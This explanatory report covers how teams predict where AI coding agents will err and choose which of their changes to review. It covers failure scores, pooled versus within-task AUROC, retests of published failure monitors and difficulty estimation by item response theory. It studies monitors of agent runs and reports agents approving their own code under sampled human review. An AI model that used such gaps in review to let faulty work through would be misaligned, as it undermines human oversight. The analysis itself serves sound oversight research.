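# Predicting where an AI agent will be wrong, and checking there

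## What it means to check an agent's work selectively

Selective checking means predicting where the errors in a piece of work are likely to be and inspecting only those parts. Tax offices do this when they audit returns that look odd. Selective checking has become pressing for AI because agents now produce work, especially computer code, faster than people can read it.

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a code editor. A model that opens the code, finds a bug, edits two files and runs the tests is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the bug is not. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last, and a *trajectory* is the record of a run. If the same agent gets the same bug report three times, that makes three runs, which may end differently.

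A *check* is any inspection that can reveal an error, such as a colleague's review, an automated test or a review by a second model. The *review budget* is the share of the work that a team can check, so a team that can read 200 changes out of 1,000 has a budget of 20%. To choose those 200 well, the team needs a *failure score*, a number that should be higher where an error is more likely. It might be 0.8 for a change that rewrites the payment system and 0.1 for one that corrects a spelling mistake. The *error predictor* that produces this score can be a formula, a trained model or the agent itself.

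### How much agents write, and who reads it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Reviewers still face the extra lines, whether or not they are useful.

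Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and its engineers then review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). Spending 15 minutes reviewing each of those 49 changes would take more than twelve hours. By October, Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code, and the team said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

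The leading AI companies are not typical. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organizations estimated that AI generated about 30% of their merged code in the first quarter of 2026. But the volume of AI-generated code outside the labs is growing fast. Amplifying (2026) counted about 514,000 public pull requests with Claude Code's marker in one week of August 2026, up from 7,700 a week the previous September. The true number is higher because one common way of merging code removes the marker.

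Code review has not kept pace with the code that agents produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million logged work events from 718 firms. They used the different dates at which firms adopted AI coding tools to isolate the tools' effect. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not fully reflect the gain. Reviews took longer, more of the changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% also named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. As Kerner (2026) notes in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, a vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so it would be weaker evidence without the support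 of Chen and Stratton's logs.

Overloaded reviewers are likely to skim. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a product meant to fix this problem, says customers report that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". A team in that position checks everything lightly, probably without having chosen to. The alternative is to read some of the changes properly and leave the rest unread.

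Automated review takes little effort, but it makes mistakes, so somebody still has to choose where to apply more laborious checks. In Kerner's article, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on proposed changes, and found in retrospect that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is more impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic's engineers had already missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

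Anthropic now uses risk to decide which of its agents' code changes people review. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, recalls that once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review. The company sorts its codebase into risk tiers and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Elsewhere, agents can approve changes, and people read a risk-weighted sample of the approvals. A risk tier combines a crude failure score with a judgment of how much harm a failure would do. Clinton does not say how many faults people find in the sample, which would show whether the tiers and weights are any good.

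### Why the forecast matters more than the average

Suppose two agents each get 10% of their tasks wrong. The first agent's errors are almost all on tasks that involve time zones, while the second's could be on any task. A team can check the first agent's time-zone work and trust the rest, but it must check everything the second agent does or accept the 10% error rate.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that a less capable system that fails systematically is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. Unpredictable failures, they argue, force an organization either to have humans review everything, which cancels much of the gain from using AI, or to take on a risk it understands too poorly to accept responsibly. They use the high jump as an analogy. If you know that an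 athlete clears two metres, you can predict what will happen at three, but you can't predict much about the next jump if you know only that the athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that somebody has found the pattern in the agent's failures. Prunty and colleagues themselves point out that AI systems' abilities are uneven and unlike those of humans, so people's intuitions about where a system will struggle are unreliable. Whether failures can be predicted in practice, and how, has to be measured.

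### What a score can forecast, and when

A forecast can be about a task, a run, or a single step or line. A predictor that is good at one of these may be useless at another.

A task-level forecast is a prediction that agents tend to get a certain kind of task wrong. Failure rates can differ widely between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of trained models). Knowing which of these two kinds a task belongs to is therefore enough for a usable failure score. But that score doesn't help identify which of three attempts at the same inference task went wrong, so it matters whether a study compares runs across many tasks or within one.

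At the level of the run, the forecast is that a particular attempt failed. A team can use it to discard that attempt and keep another, or to send one finished change to a reviewer and accept another without review. At the level of the step or line, the forecast is more specific, for example that the agent went wrong when it opened the wrong file at step 12, or that line 340 contains the fault. This is especially useful to a reviewer with a trajectory of several hundred steps, because knowing only that it contains an error saves little reading.

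Forecasts for an agent's individual steps can't simply be combined into a forecast for the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that each step builds on the agent's own earlier output, so errors at different steps are correlated. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time at each of 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins the run. With that same accuracy at every step, 82% of runs would succeed if errors were independent, up to 99% if they all fell in the same few runs, and only 80% if no run ever had more than one.

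The timing of a prediction also affects what a team can do with it. Before a run, the team has only the task and the agent's past record to go on, but it can still give the task to a person, pick another agent or set aside time for a reviewer. During the run, the trajectory so far is also available, and someone can still stop or correct the agent. After the run, the evidence is complete, and the remaining decision is what to read. Lin and colleagues consider a confidence score at the final step too late, because agents make mistakes early and sometimes irreversibly. Whether a forecast after the run is too late depends on the work. It is still in time for a code change, which usually waits for someone's approval, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

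### A thousand changes

A hypothetical team's agents produce 1,000 code changes a week, of which 100 are faulty. Its reviewers can read 200 of the changes, and they catch 70% of the faults in what they read. If they pick the 200 at random, they will on average read 20 faulty changes and catch 14. If they instead use a failure score that puts 60 of the faulty changes among the 200, they will catch 42.

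| How the team picks its 200 changes | Faulty changes read | Caught | Read and overlooked | Never read | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 14 | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| By the failure score | 60 | 42 | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| By a perfect score | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Using the score triples the number of faults caught, but more than half of all faults still get through. Of the 58 *missed errors*, 40 are in changes that nobody read, and 18 are in changes that reviewers read without catching the fault. With a perfect score, reviewers would catch 28 more faults than they do now, while perfect reviewers using the existing score would catch 18 more.

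Two measures from research on selective prediction, where a model can decline to answer and pass a case on, describe the changes that nobody checks. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the team accepts without a check, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Here it is 5% (40 faults in 800 changes), compared with 10% if the team picked which changes to read at random. Selective risk does not include the 18 faults that reviewers missed in the changes they read. If the team repairs every fault it catches, 5.8% of all 1,000 finished changes are still faulty.

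Researchers most often describe the score itself by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If a score only sorted the thousand changes into the 200 and the 800, with no useful order inside either group, its AUROC would be about 0.72. A paper may report an AUROC of around 0.7 as a success, but in this example it means that 40% of the faults go unread.

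AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated predictor gives each change in a group a 10% chance of being faulty, about one in ten of them should be faulty. Halving every probability would leave the order and the AUROC unchanged, but the predictor would no longer be calibrated. This doesn't matter to a team that always reads the 200 highest-scoring changes. It does matter to a team deciding whether a given change is worth reading, because they have to weigh the chance of a fault against the effort of reviewing it. Chow's rule, from 1970, turns that comparison into a cut-off on the score.

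Checking an agent's work can easily take more effort than it is worth. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 45 of them invalid. It caught only seven of the invalid plans and wrongly rejected one valid plan, so the 100 checks were worthwhile only if letting a bad plan through was worse than doing about 14 checks. Reading the thousand changes at random also takes about 14 readings for each fault caught. Using the failure score to choose which changes to read reduces that to fewer than five. But the score cannot make up for a weak reviewer. One that caught faults at the rate GPT-4 did here would find only about nine of the 60 faulty changes that the score selected.

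The same arithmetic can be used to compare checking everything lightly with checking some of it well. If the team spreads its hours over all 1,000 changes, each change gets a fifth of the time a careful reading would take. Skimming beats careful reading of a random sample if it finds more than 14% of faults, which is a low bar. To beat reading guided by the score, it must find more than 42%. The case for leaving most of the changes unread therefore depends almost entirely on the score, and a team without a decent one would probably do better to skim.

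Anyone who sets up such checks, or has to judge somebody else's, faces two questions. The first is whether the forecast brings enough of the faults in front of a reviewer to beat both random reading and a skim of everything. The second is what the checks miss. This needs a separate answer because the team sees the 42 faults it caught but has no record of the other 58 until something breaks. Even with a perfect forecast, the checks would miss 30 faults.

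## Whether a score detects hard tasks, weak models or bad runs

A run can fail because the task is too hard for most models, because the model is weak and fails many tasks, or because the model had a bad run on a task it usually solves. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) argues that each cause calls for a different response. For example, retrying makes sense after a bad run but wastes money on a task that the agent can't do. A failure score can be high for any of these reasons, and the AUROC that researchers usually report doesn't distinguish them.

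### How a score can look good without using the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easier task nine times and the harder task once. If each run's failure score were its task's failure rate, all ten runs of the easier task would score 0.1 and all ten runs of the harder task would score 0.9.

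The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The AUROC is the share of these pairs that the score ranks correctly, with ties counting half. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the score ranks them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed, so the score ranks them wrongly. In the other 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task, so their scores tie. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90.

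That is as high as the figures for some of the best published monitors, but the score contains no information about any individual run. It can't identify the one failed attempt at the easier task, because that attempt has the same low score as the nine successes.

*Pooled AUROC* compares failures with successes across all the runs in a dataset, and is 0.90 here. *Within-task AUROC* compares a failed run only with successful runs of the same task by the same model, and is exactly 0.50 here. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call a combination of one model and one task a *unit*, and relate the two measures by a formula:

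pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × cross-unit AUROC

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs belong to the same unit, and cross-unit AUROC is computed over the other pairs. In the Django example, *w* is 0.18 and the cross-unit AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

With only two tasks, *w* is unusually large. A benchmark of 500 tasks, half like the easier Django task and half like the harder one, with ten runs of each, would have 6.25 million pairs. Only 4,500 of them would be within a task, so *w* would be 0.07%. The pooled AUROC would still be 0.90, and the same-task pairs would contribute at most 0.0007 to it, even if the score ranked all of them correctly.

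A high pooled AUROC may still reflect real information about the run. A score that detected every failing run would reach 1.0 on both measures. But a pooled AUROC of 0.90 could equally come from a list of hard tasks.

A *run-blind reference*, a score that uses no information from the run itself, helps to distinguish detecting bad runs from detecting hard tasks or weak models. It can be based on the failure rate of other attempts at the task, the length of the task description or the name of the model. If a monitor that reads the trajectory has no higher AUROC than a run-blind reference, the monitor's AUROC is not evidence that reading the trajectory helped.

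To calculate such a reference fairly for pooled runs, researchers leave each run's own outcome out of its task's failure rate. But this distorts the AUROC within a task. The failed run of the easier Django task would score 0, because the other nine attempts all succeeded, while each successful run would score one ninth. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that the within-task AUROC would then be 0 for purely arithmetical reasons. The plain failure rate gives every run of a task the same score, so its within-task AUROC is 0.50.

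Many benchmarks record only one run per task for each model, which leaves no same-unit pairs for measuring within-task AUROC. Bulut tested a run-blind reference on 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics problems. This reference used the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem to predict whether an answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Bulut also rebuilt a published predictor that uses a model's internal activations after its first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

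### What repeated runs of agents show

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied the same test to agents, using public collections in which a model had attempted the same task several times.

| Source of the runs | Models | Tasks | Runs | Runs that failed | Units with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama-3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 83% | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 52% | 28% |
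| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 58% | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | – | 41% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | – | 35% |

LiveClawBench covers ten domains, and the other collections consist of coding tasks. Within-task AUROC includes only units with both a success and a failure, so the results don't cover tasks that a model always solves or always fails.

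Same-unit pairs made up less than 0.07% of all pairs wherever the researchers report the share. Their main run-blind reference, the difficulty oracle, scores each run by the failure rate of its unit. On the SWE-agent runs, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. They also trained predictors on the trajectory so far, using features such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and tool use. After five turns, the trajectory predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 and a within-task AUROC of 0.543. The oracle therefore did much better on pooled AUROC, the usual measure, even though it used no information about the run.

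The comparison is a little unfair to the trajectory predictor, because the oracle needs the outcomes of other attempts, which a new task doesn't have. A reference that used only the task's text and the code repository's name reached pooled AUROCs of 0.60 on SWE-agent and 0.62 on SWE-rebench. A team can therefore get near the oracle's figure only if it has a record of similar attempts or a good way to estimate difficulty in advance. LiveClawBench includes such an estimate, because its creators labeled each task with a domain and one of three difficulty levels. Those labels alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, 0.134 higher than the trajectory predictor's.

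On LiveClawBench, the researchers also measured how much a full trajectory adds to a task's record. The outcomes of the unit's other runs gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, the trajectory alone gave 0.726, and the two together gave 0.923. The trajectory therefore adds only a little information for someone who already knows how often the agent fails a task.

Task difficulty matters just as much outside coding. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the researchers split the runs by domain, model and agent configuration, and kept the 18 groups with enough mixed outcomes to analyze. In these groups, the failure rate of a task's other runs predicted a run's failure with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.90.

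### Published monitors, retested

An early-warning monitor reads the trajectory while the agent works and raises an alarm if the run seems likely to fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues retested two monitors with strong reported results.

The first monitor, from *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), reduces each trajectory to a sequence of action types, such as search, edit and run, and counts how often each type follows another. A classifier uses features such as how improbable a run's sequence is and how often each type occurs. Cho and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.941 on telecom tasks from tau2-bench and 0.799 on SWE-agent, both for complete trajectories. The original code was not available, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the monitor from its description.

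The other monitor, *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), makes benchmarking agents cheaper. After every step, one classifier estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. When either estimate is high enough, EarlyEval halts the run and records the predicted outcome.

| Monitor | Published result | Pooled AUROC in the retest | Within-task AUROC in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
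| Automata, on SWE-agent | AUROC of 0.799 on complete runs | 0.806 on complete runs, 0.565 after one turn | 0.507 after one turn |
| EarlyEval, on SWE-rebench | 13–26% fewer steps, with 89–97% of halted runs predicted correctly (on other benchmarks) | Up to 0.72 before the run, up to 0.77 at its end | 0.500 before the run, 0.49–0.52 after one step, below 0.58 at its end |

The Automata retest reproduced the published figure but still found almost no information about the individual run at its start. It also exposed a flaw in how Cho and colleagues measured early prediction. They tested the monitor at fixed fractions of the finished trajectory, such as 25% or 50%, but nobody knows when a working agent is a quarter of the way through. In the retest, the monitor scored 0.63 at the 25% mark and only 0.57 at a fixed turn that gave it about as much to read. The run's final length alone scored 0.61.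 Much of the apparent early warning therefore came from information that a live monitor wouldn't have.

A high failure rate can inflate a monitor's score too. Cho and colleagues also built a simple rule for stopping runs early and measured its F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The rule scored 0.904 on SWE-agent, where 84% of their runs failed, but they note that flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

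EarlyEval's published accuracy covers only the runs it halts, about 35% of the total at the recommended setting on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues with tests). EarlyEval learns from other agents' runs on the same benchmark, and recognizing a hard task is a good way to predict a failure if the aim is to estimate a new agent's overall score. The retest doesn't show that EarlyEval is unsuited to that purpose.

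A model's internal activations might contain a warning of failure that its visible behavior doesn't. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed from the Start* that *probes*, small classifiers trained on those activations, predict failure from the first round in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. They test each probe only on tasks that weren't in its training data, so it can't score well by memorizing tasks. But their AUROC pools runs of different tasks, so a probe could still raise its score by recognizing what hard tasks have in common.

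Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the two models from Latent Programming Horizons. After one to ten turns, the probes' within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For Laguna-XS.2, their data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53. They did not retest Ruan and colleagues' probes in the original environments, which used smaller models, so the two results don't contradict each other.

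### Warnings come late, and mostly from weak models

Failures become easier to detect as a run goes on, at least for some agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 SWE-agent runs lasting at least ten turns, so that short runs dropping out could not distort the trend. Within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, and was 0.653 among the runs that reached turn 20. But on SWE-rebench, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.

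One likely reason for the difference is that the SWE-agent runs came from weaker models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The single-model figures are rough because the collection has only 1,000 same-unit pairs, or about 60 per model. In the SWE-agent runs, within-task AUROC after ten turns was also higher for the smallest Llama model (0.636) than for the largest (0.569).

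The researchers treat this as an association, since the models differ in more than capability. A weak agent's failures may be more visible because looping or repeating a failed command is easier to spot than a plausible but wrong fix. If the trend continues, a monitor that works on today's agents could work less well when a team upgrades to a better model.

### How accurate a monitor must be before stopping runs pays

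Stopping a run that would fail saves the tokens it would still have used, but a false alarm ends a run that would have solved its task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks each policy solved, to find out when the savings outweigh the losses.

One policy used only information about tasks, choosing those with the best chance of success per token based on another model's record. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 2 million tokens, this policy solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for one that took tasks in turn. Part of that advantage depends on knowing how many tokens each task uses on average. The researchers took those averages from the complete records, which a team starting from scratch wouldn't have.

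Another policy used the Automata monitor to stop runs after five turns. On 250 held-out tasks with Laguna-XS.2, it solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the task-based policy, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the task-based policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, which is within the noise.

The researchers then simulated monitors of different quality on the same 250 tasks. With a budget of 10 million tokens, a monitor helped only if its within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84. With 5 million tokens, it needed about 0.93. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

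These thresholds come from replayed runs rather than live agents, and the researchers say the thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget. They also apply only to stopping runs to save tokens. A team deciding which finished changes to review could benefit from a much weaker score, because a false alarm would waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time rather than end a run that would have succeeded.

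### Separating the model from the task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues hold the model fixed, so their within-task figures can't show how much of a monitor's performance comes from just recognizing weak models. Shi and Assunção tested this on 3,492 runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task once, and 994 of the runs failed.

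They measured each task's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that had failed it. Their trajectory predictors used either the last eight steps or everything so far, without the task description or the model's name. The table shows results for the 2,840 runs that were still going at step 20. The columns after the pooled AUROC compare pairs of runs in which different models attempted the same task, and separate the pairs in which the generally weaker model failed from those in which the stronger one failed.

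| Score | Pooled AUROC | Same task, all pairs | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's overall failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Trajectory, last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Trajectory, all steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The trajectory predictors' same-task figure of about 0.61 seems to come largely from signs of which model was running, rather than signs that the run was failing. The last two columns show that the predictors did better than chance only when the weaker model failed, and worse than chance when the stronger one did. A predictor that detected failing runs should do better than chance whichever model failed.

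Shi and Assunção then tested whether adding a trajectory score improved a prediction based on the task's difficulty and the model's identity. In all 18 configurations, including some with a small fine-tuned language model, the change in pooled AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, which they defined in advance as within 0.02 either way.

Measuring how much runs vary requires repeated attempts at the same task, which were available in older data where two Llama models had each attempted 522 tasks at least four times. Differences between tasks accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same task by the same model for 42%. Another 4.6% came from one model being better suited to particular tasks, and almost none came from the difference in overall ability between the two models. Model ability explained more of the variation when the models were more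 varied, rising from 2.5% among the seven newer models to about 10% in a wider set of 23.

The 42% shows that bad runs are common, but they could still be unpredictable. In the Django example, 36% of the variation is between runs of the same task, and that share would be just as large if every outcome were a coin flip weighted by the task's difficulty. The evidence so far is that real trajectories contain few early warnings of a bad run.

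Shi and Assunção describe their findings as preliminary. Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark and one agent program, and the split between task and run comes from two models that are now old. Their predictors were fairly simple, so a better one might still detect a signal in the same trajectories.

### A monitor that may detect more

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a useful warning. Its monitor is a small language model that reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. The researchers ran the agent 11 times on each task and trained the monitor partly on pairs of runs, one successful and one failed, from the same task at a similar stage. This pushes the monitor to learn more than how hard the task is. They also replayed the agent's edits to see how many of the required tests passed at each point, and trained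 the monitor to estimate that progress. The monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that early warnings are weak.

The researchers tested the monitor on 100 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, each attempted five times by Qwen3.6-27B. They set it to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It caught 30.5% of the failing runs and saved 20.4% of all tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps caught 19.8% of the failing runs and saved 11.4% of all tokens.

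The monitor's advantage comes from the agent's recent steps as well as the task description. With a limit of 15% on wrongly stopped runs, the full monitor caught 58.1% of failures, compared with 44.9% without the recent steps and 48.5% without the task description. The recent steps may help partly by showing that the task is hard, since an agent can struggle in much the same way on every attempt. A within-task AUROC would settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't report one, though they could calculate it from their repeated runs.

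With the limit at 25%, the monitor stopped 194 of the 500 test runs. By the paper's percentages, about 114 of these would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. After a restart, about 23 of the 114 succeeded and about 22 of the 80 failed, so the agent's overall success rate only rose from 66.6% to 66.8%. If most of the 114 had been bad runs at tasks the agent could usually do, far more than a fifth of them should have succeeded after a restart.

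The success rate did rise to 71.8% when Wang and colleagues let the new run inspect and reuse the stopped run's code edits, but this used 44% more tokens overall. The improvement supports keeping partial work more than it supports the alarm's ability to find bad runs. The evidence also comes from one benchmark and one agent program.

### Matching the response to the cause

When a task is hard, the sensible response is to review the result more closely or hand the task to a person. Of the 994 failures in Shi and Assunção's data, 448 were on tasks that none of the seven models solved, so retrying or switching to another of the seven was unlikely to help. A score that detects only difficulty is still useful for deciding which 200 of 1,000 finished changes to read, though it will steer reviewers away from failures on easy tasks. A team making that decision is mostly comparing different tasks,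 so pooled AUROC is the right measure, as long as the test data resemble the team's own mix of work.

If the model is weak, the team should switch to a stronger one. Picking the best model for each task may add little beyond that, even though different models seem to solve different tasks. In Shi and Assunção's data, the best single model solved 76.8% of the tasks, while at least one of the seven models solved 86.8%. But some of that gap would appear even if no model had any special strengths. If one model solves every task with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, at least one of them will succeed 88% of the time, but two runs of the better model would produce at least one success 91% of the time. Simulations without special strengths produced gaps as large as the real one, and a system that chose a model for each new task solved only 0.4 percentage points more tasks than the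 best model alone, well within the margin of error.

A bad run is worth retrying, but no early score has yet been shown to pick out bad runs reliably. A difficulty score is particularly unsuitable because it rates as safe the failures that a retry is most likely to fix. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are like the easier Django task and half like the harder one. Then 90% of its failures are on hard tasks, where a retry works one time in ten, and 10% are on easy tasks, where a retry works nine times in ten. A team that wants to benefit from retries therefore needs to check the finished work, for example with a good set of tests, to find out which attempts failed.

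## Predicting errors from the task before the agent starts

A team that knows which tasks are hard for its agent can decide what to review before the agent starts. If the agent has attempted the same task many times, its past failure rate is a good guide. But most real tasks are new, so the team has to estimate their difficulty from their descriptions and from results on other tasks. Even a perfect estimate would be little help in predicting which of several runs at the same task will fail.

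### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a method from educational testing that puts test-takers and questions on the same scale. Exam designers have used it for tests such as the SAT. In AI research, the test-takers are agents and the questions are tasks. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each agent has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty β. The chance of success is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

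P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of −1, 50% if the difficulty is 1, and 12% if it is 3. A weaker agent with an ability of 0 has chances of 73%, 27% and 5% on the same three tasks. Each extra point of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they look for the values that best fit a record of which agents solved which tasks. A task that even strong agents fail gets a high difficulty, and an agent that fails tasks most others solve gets a low ability. The record can have gaps, and the fitted model can estimate an agent's chance of solving a task that only other agents have tried.

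The Rasch model assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard. That was nearly true of the two Llama models in Shi and Assunção's repeated runs. A bigger problem is that a new task has no outcomes yet, so it has no fitted difficulty.

### Estimating difficulty from the description

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fit the Rasch model to public benchmark results, then train a linear regression to predict each task's fitted difficulty from its features. For a new coding task, they estimate the difficulty β with the regression and the agent's ability θ from its past results, then use the Rasch formula to calculate the agent's chance of success.

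They use two types of feature. One is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The other is a set of ratings from two language models. Claude Opus 4.6 grades each task against a rubric that includes how complex the fix is, how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy the result is to verify. GPT-5.4 explores the code repository and rates what it finds.

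To test the predictor, the researchers repeatedly trained it on four fifths of a benchmark's tasks and predicted the outcomes on the remaining fifth. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used SWE-bench Pro (harder tasks from more varied repositories), GSO (making programs run faster) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work). The table shows the AUROC as the ratings use more information. The first row uses only each agent's average success rate. The last row uses difficulties fitted to all the outcomes, including the ones to be predicted, so its AUROC is a ceiling for the predictor.

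| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Fitted difficulty (ceiling) | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

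Teams doing real work usually have neither the tests nor the reference solution that a benchmark's designers have, so the row for the problem statement matters most. Using the problem statement improves on the agent's average by only about 0.06 or 0.07 on three benchmarks and not at all on GSO. Exploring the repository, which a team can do before the run, adds less than 0.02. Teams that write their tests before the agent starts might do better, at least on work like SWE-bench Verified.

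The choice of rating model can matter too. When Ge and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 for most of the ratings, the AUROC of their combined predictor fell from 0.80 to 0.70 on GSO but changed by less than 0.02 on the other benchmarks.

### Why a constant guess scores 0.715

The first row of the table is far above 0.5, even though it uses no information about the task, because the AUROC pools runs by strong and weak agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) measured this effect on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, in areas including coding, mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and office work. When every task was given the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised it to 0.806, although this can't rank tasks within a benchmark. The ceiling, using fitted difficulties,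 was 0.937.

Differences between agents can't help a team predict errors if it uses only one agent. For that team, a constant guess has an AUROC of 0.5, and Ge and colleagues' table doesn't show how well the problem statement would rank the team's tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer therefore used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the order of the predicted difficulties matches the order of the fitted ones within each benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. To predict difficulty, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of the task, its environment and the actions open to the agent, and it wrote up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about this description. They then used smaller open models to measure how uncertain each next token of the reasoning is (its entropy).

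| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

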